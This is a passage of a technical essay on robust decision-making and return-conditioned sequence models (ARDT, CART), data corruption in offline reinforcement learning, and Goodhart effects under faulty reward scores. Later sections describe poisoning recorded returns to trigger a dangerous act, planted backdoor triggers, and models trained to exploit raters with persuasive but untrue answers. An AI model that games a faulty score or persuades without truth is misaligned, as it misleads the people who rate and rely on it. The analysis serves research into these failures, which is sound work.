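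Without rectangularity, finding the worst case for a single fixed policy is NP-hard, and so widely regarded as intractable, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026). Grand-Clément (2026) proves this in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* with the example of a traveller who earns 1 for each visit to a home town and has no decisions to make. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road and tries to keep the traveller away from home, but the probabilities on the roads into each town must add up to 1, which links the adversary's choices in different towns. The adversary can reach the lowest conceivable return only if some round trip passes through every town exactly once, and deciding whether such a trip exists is known to be NP-hard.

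### What the adversary sees

*The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) defines two strengths of rectangularity. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, the adversary chooses the odds separately for each pair of state and action. Under s-rectangularity, it chooses separately for each state, but one choice can affect several actions in that state. This difference determines whether a policy should randomize.

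Consider a prize behind one of two doors, a simplified version of an example from Grand-Clément. The prize is behind the left door with unknown probability p, so the left door wins with probability p and the right door with probability 1 − p. A policy that always opens the same door can guarantee nothing, because p might be 0 or 1. A policy that tosses a coin wins with probability

½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½,

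whatever p is. This set is s-rectangular, because p links the two doors. If the adversary could set each door's odds separately, it would make both doors lose, and the coin would not help. Grand-Clément shows that under (s, a)-rectangularity some best policy never randomizes. Under s-rectangularity, according to *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), Wiesemann and colleagues found a case in which every best policy does.

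The coin helps because the adversary commits to p before seeing how it lands. A real opponent may not have to commit first. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) describes a zero-sum Markov game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, in which the opponent moves after seeing the state and the player's action. By contrast, the adversary in a robust Markov decision process usually picks the odds once, before the episode begins. Repeating the door game ten times shows how much this difference matters.

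| How the prize gets its place | Wins the best policy can guarantee on average |
|---|---|
| Always behind the same unknown door | 9.5 |
| Drawn each round with the same unknown odds | 5 |
| Hidden anew each round by an opponent who can't see the player's choice | 5 |
| Moved by an opponent who has seen the player's choice | 0 |

In the first case, the player guesses once, learns where the prize is and wins the other nine rounds. This requires a policy that remembers what happened, because one that ignores the past can guarantee only 5. In the second case, memory doesn't raise the guarantee, because the unknown odds may be even.

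So the same set of odds can support very different guarantees. Iyengar proves that, under (s, a)-rectangularity, a policy that ignores the past has the same worst case whether the adversary fixes the odds once or changes them at every visit. A policy that learns as it goes can do better against fixed odds, and planning as if the odds could change at every visit gives up some of that advantage. Iyengar suggests that changing odds suit road traffic better than fast data networks, because road conditions can shift before a driver returns to the same junction.

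### Conditioning leans toward the best case

Exponential conditioning values an action by log E[exp(R)], where R is the return that follows it. We can compare this with robustness by writing it as a choice among altered environments. Let P be the real odds of each result and Q any altered odds. Then

log E[exp(R)] = max over Q of { E_Q[R] − KL(Q ‖ P) },

−log E[exp(−R)] = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + KL(Q ‖ P) }.

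The first formula describes a helper who changes the odds in the agent's favour, and the second describes an adversary who changes them against the agent. Both incur the same KL divergence penalty for each change.

The first has the same proof as the earlier result that exponential weighting maximizes average return minus a KL penalty, except that the odds are altered instead of the policy. Replacing R with −R and reversing the sign gives the second.

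In a gamble with equal chances of 5 and −15, the helper makes 5 almost certain, so the average return rises to about 5. Subtracting the penalty for changing the odds, ln 2 or about 0.7, gives a value of about 4.3. The adversary makes −15 almost certain, and adding its penalty of about 0.7 gives about −14.3. The ordinary average is −5. A sure reward of 1 is worth 1 under all three methods, so only exponential conditioning, the method with the helper, prefers the gamble.

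Conditioning therefore shifts the value up from the ordinary average, while robustness shifts it down. For longer tasks, Iyengar defines an optimistic value by replacing the minimum over the possible odds in the robust equation with a maximum. The backward calculation in Levine's tutorial also takes a maximum over the odds, but it subtracts a penalty for changing them instead of setting a fixed limit on the changes.

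A fixed limit and a price are closely related. Iyengar shows that if the adversary may choose any odds within a KL divergence of t from the estimate, the worst average return is

max over γ ≥ 0 of { −γt − γ · log E[exp(−R/γ)] },

where γ acts as the price of each unit of divergence. In the gamble on 10 or −10, lowering the chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4 takes a divergence of 0.081. With that limit, the best γ is about 24.7. The logarithm is then zero, which leaves −24.7 × 0.081 = −2, the worst case in the first table. At a price of 1, altering the odds is so cheap that the same gamble would be worth −9.1.

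Labeling records with expected returns removes the optimism but doesn't account for the worst case. This gamble would get a label of 2, so a request for 2 would select it. Its worst-case return is −2, and Tang and colleagues relabel their records with worst-case returns.

### How wide the set should be

Whether a robust policy is reasonably cautious or too cautious depends on how wide the set is. The gamble on 10 or −10 has a higher expected reward than the sure option whenever its chance of winning exceeds 0.55, so a robust policy would gamble if the range ran from 0.56 to 0.64.

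Iyengar sets the limit t from the number of records. With two possible results and n records of an action, t = 1.92/n gives a set that contains the true probabilities with about 95% confidence. After 15 wins in 25 recorded gambles, the set includes win probabilities from about 0.41 to 0.78, and the robust policy does not gamble. At the same win rate, it needs about 370 records before it gambles. If the true win probability is 0.6, each gamble it skips until then lowers the expected reward by 1.

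Iyengar measured how much reward a robust policy gives up in three randomly generated problems, in which a program had to decide when to stop a changing process and collect a reward. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimated odds were correct. Under the worst odds in the set, it earned more than 2.5 times as much, but it was certain to do better there because it was designed for those odds. The two policies differed in only a few states, which may explain why the robust one gave up so little under the estimated odds. Iyengar called the experiments preliminary.

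The extra computation is usually manageable. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that their robust method has the same worst-case complexity as ordinary planning. In Iyengar's tests with a different kind of uncertainty set, robust planning took about twice as long with 500 states (8.8 seconds against 4.7) and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

Longer tasks make it harder to choose a width. Grand-Clément notes that the guarantee holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true odds. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the designer uses separate data to estimate a 95% confidence range for the odds at each step. The chance that all ten ranges contain the true odds is about 60%. To restore 95% confidence overall, the designer has to widen each range to about 99.5% confidence.

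Wider ranges make the guarantee more pessimistic, because a rectangular adversary uses the bottom of every range at once. If each of ten steps has an estimated success rate of 95% and a range that goes down to 90%, the estimated chance of completing all ten is 60%, but the guaranteed chance is 35%. That caution is reasonable if one hidden fault could affect every step. If the estimation errors are independent, the ten true rates are very unlikely to all lie at the bottom of their ranges.

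A set can also be too narrow in ways that its confidence level doesn't show. Suppose the records contain 100 fast drives and no crashes. The true crash rate could easily be 2%, but Iyengar's KL-based set allows only a rate of zero, because the divergence is infinite if a result absent from the data has any probability. The pessimistic formula has the same problem, since it reweights only results that have some probability under the estimate. Another of Iyengar's sets limits the total difference between the probabilities, so the adversary can assign some probability to a crash even if none was recorded. The designer still has to list crashes among the possible results and say how bad they are.

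A confidence range also doesn't correct for a hidden confounder. In the prize-and-frog game with the option to walk away, 220 of the 240 boxes that players opened held the prize, which gives a 95% range of roughly 88% to 95%. But the policy finds the prize only 50% of the time, so more records would only narrow the range around the wrong number.

An opponent who improves causes a similar error. If beginners blocked a winning move in 100 of 1,000 recorded games, the range for their blocking rate is about 8% to 12%, but a strong opponent might block it every time. *ORVIT* (2025) applies the robust Bellman equation to a learner that gathers new experience as it acts. Tang and colleagues learn worst-case returns from fixed records, so their minimum covers only the opponent moves in those records.

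## Can worst-case relabelling hold up against an opponent?

A recorded win may show only that the opponent played badly. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a one-stage game in which the policy picks one of two actions and the opponent sees the choice before replying. Either action returns 6 if the opponent replies badly. Against the best reply, one returns 0 and the other 1. The payoffs in this table follow that pattern.

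| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3.67 | 0 |
| Action B | 1 | 6 | – | 3.50 | 1 |

If both players in the records moved at random, a return of 6 followed action A a third of the time and action B half the time, so a policy conditioned on 6 picks A in 40% of games. Against an opponent who always finds the best reply, this policy averages 0.6. If the records are labelled with expected returns instead, A has the higher label, so a policy conditioned on the higher label always picks A and gets 0. With worst-case labels, A is labelled 0 and B is labelled 1, so the policy always picks B and gets 1.

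Tang and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 random games. When conditioned on a high return, a Decision Transformer trained on worst-case labels secured the return of 1, but the standard Decision Transformer and ESPER, which labels episodes with average returns, could not.

The plain Decision Transformer also secured a return of 1 when conditioned on about 1, because only action B ever returns exactly 1. But conditioning on a modest return doesn't work in every game. If an opponent rather than chance chooses the results in the three-action gamble, the worst cases are −15, −6 and 1. A policy conditioned on 1 still picks the second action a third of the time, so it averages −1.33 against a strong opponent. ESPER does well here because the sure action has both the best average and the best worst case.

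### Which opponents the guarantee covers

Tang and colleagues prove a theorem about when a conditioned policy reaches its target z in every episode. The theorem assumes that reaching the target reveals nothing about chance events, which holds in games without dice or shuffled cards. The policy then always reaches z if the new opponent satisfies

P_new(reply | history, action) = P_records(reply | history, action, z reached).

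As in the proof for reliable targets, the policy then produces the same mix of episodes as the selected records, all of which reached z.

The right-hand side describes the recorded opponent only in the games that reached the target. In the one-stage game with a target of 6, this is an opponent who always gives the worst possible reply, 3 to A and 2 to B. The result is therefore narrower than a guarantee against the recorded opponent, which is how Tang and colleagues describe it. The recorded opponent replied at random, and against random replies the policy given a target of 6 averages only 3.57.

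The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a policy may also succeed against other opponents, for example by choosing a move that wins against every reply. However, the records can distinguish such moves from those that won through the opponent's mistakes only if they also include games in which the opponent replied well.

### Learning the worst case from records

Tang and colleagues' Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer (ARDT) looks for those games. It labels each action with the return that the policy can still secure if the opponent replies as well as possible and the policy then plays as well as possible. Write W(s, a) for this label and b for the opponent's reply. Then

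W(s, a) = min over recorded b of { r + E[ max over recorded a′ of W(s′, a′) ] }.

This rule is the robust Bellman equation, with the minimum taken over the opponent's recorded replies instead of a set of possible transition probabilities. The maximum over the policy's next moves matters as much as the minimum, because a reply that looks damaging may leave the policy an excellent next move, and a strong opponent would take that into account.

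If the labels are exact and chance does not affect the result, the reward plus the highest label in the next state is at least W(s, a) for any recorded reply the opponent chooses. A policy that always takes the action with the highest label therefore collects a total reward at least as large as its first label.

A tabular program could compute W directly in a small game. For larger ones, Tang and colleagues use expectile regression, which fits an estimate to data but penalizes errors in one direction more than in the other. The loss is

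L(u) = |α − 1(u > 0)| · u²,

where u is the estimate minus the observed value, and 1(u > 0) equals 1 if the estimate is too high and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, both kinds of error cost the same and the estimate settles at the average. At α = 0.01, an estimate that is too high costs 99 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles near the lowest value in the data. At α = 0.99 it settles near the highest.

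For the one-stage game with random replies, exact fitting gives these labels:

| α | Action A | Action B | Higher label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.67 | 3.50 | A |
| 0.3 | 2.54 | 2.50 | A |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | B |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.05 | B |

The full procedure uses two networks. One estimates the value of an action, and the other estimates the value of an action together with the opponent's reply.

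1. Train both networks on the recorded returns-to-go.
2. Hold the first network fixed and train the second to predict the reward plus the value of the policy's next action, with α = 0.99, which approximates the maximum over next actions.
3. Hold the second network fixed and train the first to match it, with α = 0.01, which approximates the minimum over replies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until information about the end of the game has reached the beginning.
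5. Replace the return-to-go at every recorded step with the first network's estimate.
6. Train an ordinary Decision Transformer on the relabelled records.

Step 4 takes many rounds in a long task. Connect Four games lasted at most 22 steps in these experiments, and 44 rounds were enough to cover them. The robot recordings lasted 1,000 steps but received only 50 rounds, so their labels reflected the opponent's best play over just part of each episode.

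Worst-case relabelling still requires someone to choose a target return. Suppose a user requests the guaranteed return of 1, and the opponent then makes a mistake that leads to a state where the policy could secure 6. Because the target is still 1, the policy may pick an action worth only 1. Tang and colleagues instead request high returns, such as 6 in the one-stage game, where no action has a worst-case label above 1. The method therefore relies on the network extrapolating toward the action with the highest label, which it did in the small games.

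### Replies that nobody recorded

W takes the minimum only over replies that appear in the data. If the recorded opponents never played reply 1 to action A, the lowest recorded return after A is 5, so ARDT labels A with about 5 and chooses it over B. An opponent who plays reply 1 then reduces the policy's return to 0.

Rare replies cause a milder version of the same error, because an expectile depends on how often each value occurs. Suppose the recorded opponents chose reply 1 in 1% of their answers to A and split the rest evenly between the other two replies. With α = 0.01, the label is 2.75 for A and 1.05 for B, so the policy still picks A, whose true worst case is 0. A smaller α would correct this if the network fitted the data exactly, but the label would then depend on very few records.

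ARDT uses only recorded moves because a network's estimates for unfamiliar ones can be badly wrong. Some methods for learning games from fixed records deal with this by assuming low values where data are scarce. Tang and colleagues left this out because they found the amount of pessimism hard to tune.

The records therefore need to include strong opponents, or at least weak ones who sometimes happen to play strong replies. The alternating estimates help when the opponents are weak, because they can combine a good reply from one game with a good continuation from another.

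### Results in Connect Four

Tang and colleagues trained their method on a mixture of Connect Four games, some in which both players moved almost at random and others in which both chose a perfect move 90% of the time. The policy moved first. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The test opponents played perfectly on a fixed share of their turns and at random on the rest. The numbers in brackets are the spread of the results.

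| Perfect moves by opponent | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 (0.09) | 0.44 (0.09) | 0.55 (0.11) |
| 50% | −0.28 (0.05) | 0.00 (0.10) | 0.11 (0.22) |
| 70% | −0.57 (0.06) | −0.42 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.09) |
| 100% | −1.00 (0.00) | −0.98 (0.01) | −1.00 (0.00) |

ARDT did better than the plain Decision Transformer against every imperfect opponent. Its lead over ESPER was within the spread against the 30% and 50% opponents, but clear against the 70% opponent. Assuming no games were drawn, ARDT won 51% of its games against the 70% opponent, ESPER won 29% and the Decision Transformer won 22%.

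ARDT lost every game against a perfect opponent. The first player can force a win in Connect Four, so the policy must have made at least one losing mistake each time. An opponent that plays perfectly on only 70% of turns usually gives the policy a chance to recover, because it makes at least one random move in about 97% of games in which it takes ten turns, whereas a perfect opponent gives no such chance. The worst-case labels therefore made the policy harder to beat, but did not give it the guarantee that holds in theory with exact labels and complete data.

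Worst-case labels can also be too cautious. Tang and colleagues varied α against an opponent that played at random half the time. Lowering α helped at first, but performance dropped at 0.01, the value they list for their main experiments. ARDT still beat the Decision Transformer at that value.

One problem with worst-case labels is that they ignore how hard it is for the opponent to find a winning reply. Suppose two moves both lose against perfect play, and the opponent has seven possible replies to each. Only one reply to the first move wins for the opponent, while all seven replies to the second do. Both moves get a label of −1, even though the first averages 0.71 against random replies and a sensible player in a lost position would choose it.

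Worst-case relabelling doesn't always lower the average score. Tang and colleagues tested methods in a small game with several stages, against an opponent who played at random 20% of the time. ARDT averaged 5.21, the Decision Transformer 5.19 and ESPER 4.67.

### Results with simulated robots

In the robot tests, the opponent controls part of the force on the robot's body, and the policy controls the rest. Tang and colleagues mixed recordings of trained policies with small, medium or large amounts of recordings that contained more random actions. They ran each method against eight trained opponents and reported the worst result. The table gives means over five training runs, with spreads in brackets.

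| Robot and amount of random data | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, small | 112 (63) | 67 (6) | **478** (220) |
| Hopper, medium | 330 (287) | 103 (12) | **482** (84) |
| Hopper, large | 299 (320) | 63 (12) | **332** (187) |
| Walker, small | **430** (32) | 381 (157) | 406 (40) |
| Walker, medium | 391 (21) | 427 (30) | **508** (62) |
| Walker, large | 413 (55) | **503** (31) | 493 (109) |
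| Half-cheetah, small | 1416 (49) | **1692** (63) | 1509 (34) |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 1229 (171) | **1726** (112) | 1595 (138) |
| Half-cheetah, large | 1493 (33) | 1700 (33) | **1766** (151) |

ARDT had the highest mean on five of the nine datasets. Several of those leads are small compared with the spreads, and the most convincing lead is on the hopper dataset with little random data. ESPER, which ignores the worst case, had the highest mean on three datasets.

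Two details of the test favour all the methods. Tang and colleagues tried the same set of targets for each method and kept the best result, which a developer could do only by facing the opponents beforehand. They also took the worst result against only eight opponents, so these numbers are upper limits on the true worst case.

The ranking also depends on whether the policies receive the opponent's past actions as input. In the main test, none did. When Tang and colleagues added these actions, ARDT came first on only three of the nine datasets, and its scores fell on eight.

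On the hopper task with a lot of random data, ARDT averaged a return of 747 without an opponent, compared with 809 for the Decision Transformer. Adding the opponents lowered ARDT's return by 415 and the Decision Transformer's by 511. One would expect a cautious policy to score lower without an opponent but lose less when one is added. The spreads are large, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

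### When chance joins the opponent

The formula for W averages over chance, but ARDT's training doesn't. In step 2, the second network is trained on many different values for the same action and reply, and its output moves toward the highest. Taking the highest is justified where the values differ because the policy chose different next actions, but not where they differ because of luck, which the policy can't control.

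Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, show the consequences in a two-stage game. The policy can take a safe action that always pays 8, or a tempting one. After the tempting action, the opponent has two replies. The first leads with 90% probability to a state where the policy can choose among payoffs of 5, 5 and 0, and with 10% probability to a state with payoffs of 15, 1 and 2. The second reply always leads to the state with the 15. A strong opponent therefore gives the first reply, and the tempting action is worth

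0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6.

The policy should take the safe 8. But if the recorded players moved at random, ARDT's loss with α at 0.99 gives the first reply a value of about 12.3, because the rare 15 raises the estimate. The tempting action then gets a label of about 12.4, so a policy conditioned on a high return takes it. The policy is copying lucky wins, although ARDT was built to stop policies from copying wins over weak opponents.

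The 2025 method, the Conservative Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer (CART), adds a third network so that choice, opposition and chance each get their own estimate:

V(s′) = max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

Q̄(s, a, b) = E[r + V(s′)],

Q(s, a) = min over b of Q̄(s, a, b).

Expectile regression approximates the maximum and the minimum, while ordinary squared error gives the average. In the two-stage game, V is 5 in the first state and 15 in the second. The opponent's two replies are therefore worth 6 and 15 to the policy. The safe action keeps its label of 8, which is higher than the minimum of 6, so the policy chooses it.

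ARDT can still choose the better action in some games that involve chance. Tang and colleagues had already tested it on a random version of the one-stage game, in which the better action led to the worse branch 10% of the time. With a small α, ARDT reached the best achievable average, 0.9. The rare outcome was the bad one, so an estimate that leaned toward the best result still ranked the better action higher.

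CART is less cautious than its name suggests. Its labels assume the worst case over the opponent's replies but average over chance. If the rare payoff in the two-stage game were 100 instead of 15, the tempting action would average 14.5 and CART would choose it, even though it would return only 5 in nine games out of ten.

The evidence for CART comes from five small synthetic games and one slightly longer one. The records came from random play and covered every possible course of each game. CART had the highest average worst-case return across the five games and the least variation. Those tests provide little evidence about large games with incomplete records, where ARDT had the most trouble.

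Tang, Cheng and Kumar propose simple forms of poker as a next step, but poker players must hide what they are doing, a difficulty that neither method addresses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each action loses to some reply, so each gets a worst-case label of −1. A policy conditioned on −1 therefore copies how often the recorded player used each action. If that player favoured rock, an observant opponent will play paper. The safe policy picks among all three at random, but a label attached to a single action can't represent the value of mixing them.

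### An adversary who alters the records

An adversary can also tamper with the data before training. When Chen and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer, they warned that because the model chooses actions based on a desired return, someone who altered the rewards could cause unintended behaviour.

In theory, tampering with recorded returns is a considerable danger. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recordings contain a dangerous act, and an attacker raises the returns recorded for those 10 above all the others. A policy conditioned on the top 1% then always performs the act. This is within the 1/q bound, but the attacker now determines which recordings are selected. Conditioning on an ordinary return would avoid the altered recordings.

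In experiments, however, the Decision Transformer has performed better than most value-based methods when trained on corrupted data. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, altered 30% of the recorded states, actions or rewards in nine sets of robot recordings. They added random noise in one series of tests and chose harmful changes in another, for example by shifting each selected action toward one that a trained value function rated poorly. Scores are averages on a scale where 100 is an expert's score.

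| Method | Random changes | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 31.1 | 25.5 |
| CQL | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| RIQL, a value-based method built for corrupted data | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 57.8 | 54.3 |

Most of these datasets were deliberately small, some with only 50 demonstrations, and value-based methods often do badly with so little data. On three full-sized datasets with random corruption, RIQL averaged 47.0 and the Decision Transformer 48.9. RIQL did better when actions or rewards were corrupted, but the Decision Transformer did much better when states were corrupted. Xu and colleagues say RIQL may have needed longer training on the full datasets.

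Harmful changes to the recorded actions hurt the Decision Transformer most, cutting its average score to 22.1, compared with 48.4 for changes to states and 54.7 for changes to rewards. This makes sense because the method learns by copying those actions.

The high score for rewards is limited evidence of robustness, because the harmful change reversed the sign of rewards at randomly chosen steps. If an episode earns 3 at each of 1,000 steps, reversing 30% of them lowers its return from 3,000 to about 1,200. The returns of all other episodes shrink by roughly the same proportion, so the best episodes still have the highest labels. The experiment doesn't test an attacker who alters only selected episodes, which could change the ranking.

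Some of the apparent robustness may also come from the benchmark recordings. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained several methods, including the Decision Transformer, with rewards that were all zero, random or the negative of the true ones. The policies still did well on many datasets. Their explanation is that many offline methods avoid situations outside the data, and many recordings stop when the robot falls, so staying within the data means staying upright. They do not list the Decision Transformer among the algorithms their proof covers, but a simpler argument applies to it. If every reward is zero, every episode has the same label, so the model just imitates the recordings and a good score reflects their quality.

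They therefore recommend testing every method with wrong rewards as well as right ones, to see how much its score depends on the rewards. They also warn that a dataset's bias can conflict with what the user wants, and then even correct rewards may lead to bad behaviour.

Xu and colleagues' Robust Decision Transformer adds three protections. It randomly hides part of its internal description of each input during training, so it depends less on any one number. It gives each training example the weight exp(−β · δ²), where δ is the model's prediction error. With β = 1, an error of 0.5 leaves 78% of the weight, and an error of 2 leaves less than 2%. Late in training, it replaces recorded actions or rewards with its own predictions where the two differ greatly. Together, the protections raised the score under harmful action changes from 22.1 to 45.3.

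The corrections are risky in safety-critical work because a surprising, rare action can still be correct. The method may flag a driver's emergency stop as a recording error. When the corrections began, about 80% to 90% of the flagged actions had really been altered, so the method would have overwritten some genuine ones.

Deleting suspicious steps works badly for a different reason, which is that the Decision Transformer and its robust version need unbroken sequences. Both stopped working when Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, removed the corrupted steps from a dataset. Their method instead trains one model to detect corrupted steps and another to reconstruct them. When states, actions and rewards were all corrupted at random, this raised the Decision Transformer's average score from 32.7 to 41.0 and that of implicit Q-learning, a value-based method, from 19.0 to 34.0. The Decision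 Transformer kept its lead over the value-based methods in all four test conditions. This does not independently confirm the 2024 results, because the two teams share three members and some of the scores are identical.

A model that resists false rewards can still be vulnerable to other attacks. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *TrojanTO* that manipulated rewards had little effect on return-conditioned sequence models. They also found that an attacker who tampers with a trained model can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model take an action the attacker chose.

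Worst-case relabelling could remove some of the natural resistance to bad data, because it gives extreme values more influence. Suppose that a move midway through an episode has only one recorded reply and always earns a reward of 1, with no reward afterwards, but 1% of the records falsely show a reward of 100. CART's averaging step would give the average, about 2. With α at 0.99, ARDT would estimate about 50 for the same move and reply.

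## Does conditioning exploit a faulty score less than maximizing does?

A score can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it, because the program that rates answers makes mistakes, and so do the people whose judgements it learned from. If an answer's true value is V and the error in its score is X, then its score is U = V + X. Conditioning and maximization both favour answers with a high U, which can come from a high V or a high X. How much comes from each depends mainly on how often very large errors occur.

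### Ordinary errors and enormous ones

Suppose that V and X are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. Swapping them would change nothing, so on average they contribute equally to any score u:

E[V | U = u] = E[X | U = u] = u/2.

Half of any excess is therefore real. The real share equals the variance of V divided by the variance of U, so it is smaller when errors vary more than true values. If the errors' standard deviation is three times that of the true values, only a tenth of the excess is real. Harder selection still raises the average true value. When V and X both have a standard deviation of 1, the top 1% of answers by score have an average true value of 1.9, and the top millionth average 3.5.

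Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain this by how quickly a bell curve falls. Fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above average are also at least five above it. Huge errors are therefore so rare that most high scores combine a fairly good answer with a fairly large error in its favor. In a heavy-tailed distribution, an enormous value is only a little rarer than a very large one, so high scores can come most often from a single enormous error.

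They prove that as the required score rises, the expected true value of the selected answers falls back to the average of all answers if the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. If large errors instead become rare faster than in an exponential distribution, the expected true value keeps rising, as long as true value has no upper limit.

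To see how the fall happens, suppose a faulty rating program adds 100 points to one answer in 1,000, regardless of quality, and scores all the others exactly. Suppose also that V has a standard deviation of 1.

| Minimum score | Answers that reach it | Share of these with the fault | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 4% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 43% | 1.89 |
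| 4 | 0.10% | 97% | 0.13 |

Selecting modestly for high scores helps, but selecting harder leaves almost nothing except faulty scores. A user who requests a score between 2 and 3 avoids the fault and gets an average true value of 2.32, which supports the earlier advice to request a high but ordinary rating. Maximization has no upper limit, so it would always produce an answer with the fault. Requesting a score in this range protects less well against a fault that adds only two or three points.

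Selecting hard on a faulty score can do worse on average than picking at random, but only if the errors depend on true value. Suppose 1% of plans are elaborate ones with a true value of −2 and score errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4. The other plans are like those in the bell-curve example. Nearly every plan that scores above 8 is then an elaborate one, so the selected plans average about −2. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's essay thought this kind of dependence was the usual case. A judge may rate ordinary proposals accurately but misjudge one that contains very clever manipulation, so the judge's errors don't behave like random noise.

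### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the analysis to maximization with a KL penalty. Loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true value if the score's errors are light-tailed, but if they are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score while being hardly more useful than the base model.

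The reason is that a few extreme outputs cost very little KL divergence. Take the base model and replace a share p of its outputs with outputs of its own that score above t. The divergence is then at most

p · ln(1 / P(U ≥ t)).

Suppose scores above t occur with probability 1/t², and a fraction p of outputs is replaced with outputs scoring above t. With t at one million and p at 0.001, the average score rises by at least about 1,000, while the divergence from the original distribution is at most 0.028 nats. The other 99.9% of outputs are unchanged, so the average true value barely moves. Raising t further reduces the divergence needed for each point of score. No weight β on the divergence penalty prevents this, because exponential weighting has an infinite normalizing constant and the usual equivalence with conditioning no longer holds.

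Conditioning on the top fraction q remains well defined and keeps the 1/q bound when the model produces the whole output. However, Thomas and Kwa's theorem implies that the average true value of the selected outputs also falls back toward the base model's as q shrinks. Kwa and colleagues found that the tails of existing reward models were consistent with light-tailed error, so other sources of reward may be more dangerous.

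A commenter on Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022) gives a finite example: a million normal sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence scoring 100,000. The exponential-weighting formula gives these results for maximization with a KL penalty.

| Method | Chance of the adversarial sentence | Average score of the other sentences |
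|---|---|---|
| Condition on a score above 99 | 0.01% | 99.5 |
| Maximize, β = 5,000 | 99.8% | 50.2 |
| Maximize, β = 7,200 | 52% | 50.1 |
| Maximize, β = 22,000 | 0.01% | 50.0 |
| Cap scores at 100, then maximize with β = 0.5 | 0.02% | 99.5 |

Unless scores are capped, any penalty strong enough to suppress the adversarial sentence also removes practically all the improvement in the other sentences. Capping scores lets maximization do almost as well as conditioning, because conditioning's advantage here comes from disregarding how far a score exceeds the threshold, and a cap has the same effect. Both methods require the developer to know roughly how high a score can be and still be believable.

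### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. No answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the base model, so best-of-100 has a limit similar to that of conditioning on the top 1%.

Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared it with reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, and trained smaller models on its ratings to serve as faulty proxy scores. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and checked them with the large one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The curves they fitted to the large model's score were

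- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

with separate values of a and b for each method. Both curves rise and then fall, so either method eventually makes answers worse by the standard that matters. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If errors were independent and followed a bell curve, exponential weighting would raise true value in proportion to d forever, so the falling part points to errors of a less forgiving kind.

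Shlegeris cites the finding that the relation between proxy score and true score was similar for selection and maximization, so selection gave little extra protection at an equal proxy score. Shlegeris doubts that such evidence should change anyone's view of the long-term situation much.

Reinforcement learning had moved much further from the base model than best-of-n had when it reached the same proxy score. Best-of-n can therefore look better at equal KL divergence even where the two methods differ little at equal score. The extra distance could still matter for harms that neither score measures. According to one commenter, reinforcement learning often finds texts 30 nats or more from the base model's usual output. Best-of-n would need about ten trillion samples to go that far, and the commenter wasn't confident that this would be safe either.

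The commenter davidad raised a different limitation. The experiment compares a trained rating model with a substitute for a person's quick verdict. Davidad was more worried about the gap between a quick verdict and what a research group would conclude with unlimited time and help. An answer might persuade the person but not the group.

### Causes and correlates of a high score

Davidad expected reinforcement learning to exploit raters' mistakes more than filtering does. Raters tend to prefer an impressive but invented answer to "I don't know". In human writing, signs of careful reasoning often accompany careful reasoning, and a model trained to predict that writing preserves some of this correlation. Filtering the model's finished answers keeps the correlation, but reinforcement learning changes the model itself, which may then produce the signs without the reasoning.

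Erik Jenner, another commenter, gave a statistical version. Suppose persuasiveness and truth each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The most persuasive of 1,000 answers will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in persuasiveness and, on average, 1.6 above in truth. Training could instead reach the same score by raising every answer's persuasiveness by 3.2 without making any answer truer.

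Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, described a three-part model that could behave this way. Part A produces material that is both true and persuasive, part B material that is only true, and part C material that is only persuasive. Each part's output varies from answer to answer, and fixed weights that sum to 1 determine how much each part contributes. In a numerical example, the three weights are equal, the outputs average 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and each has a standard deviation of 1.

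| Policy | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Answers with a persuasiveness of 2 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Weights trained for maximum persuasiveness | 2.00 | 0.00 |

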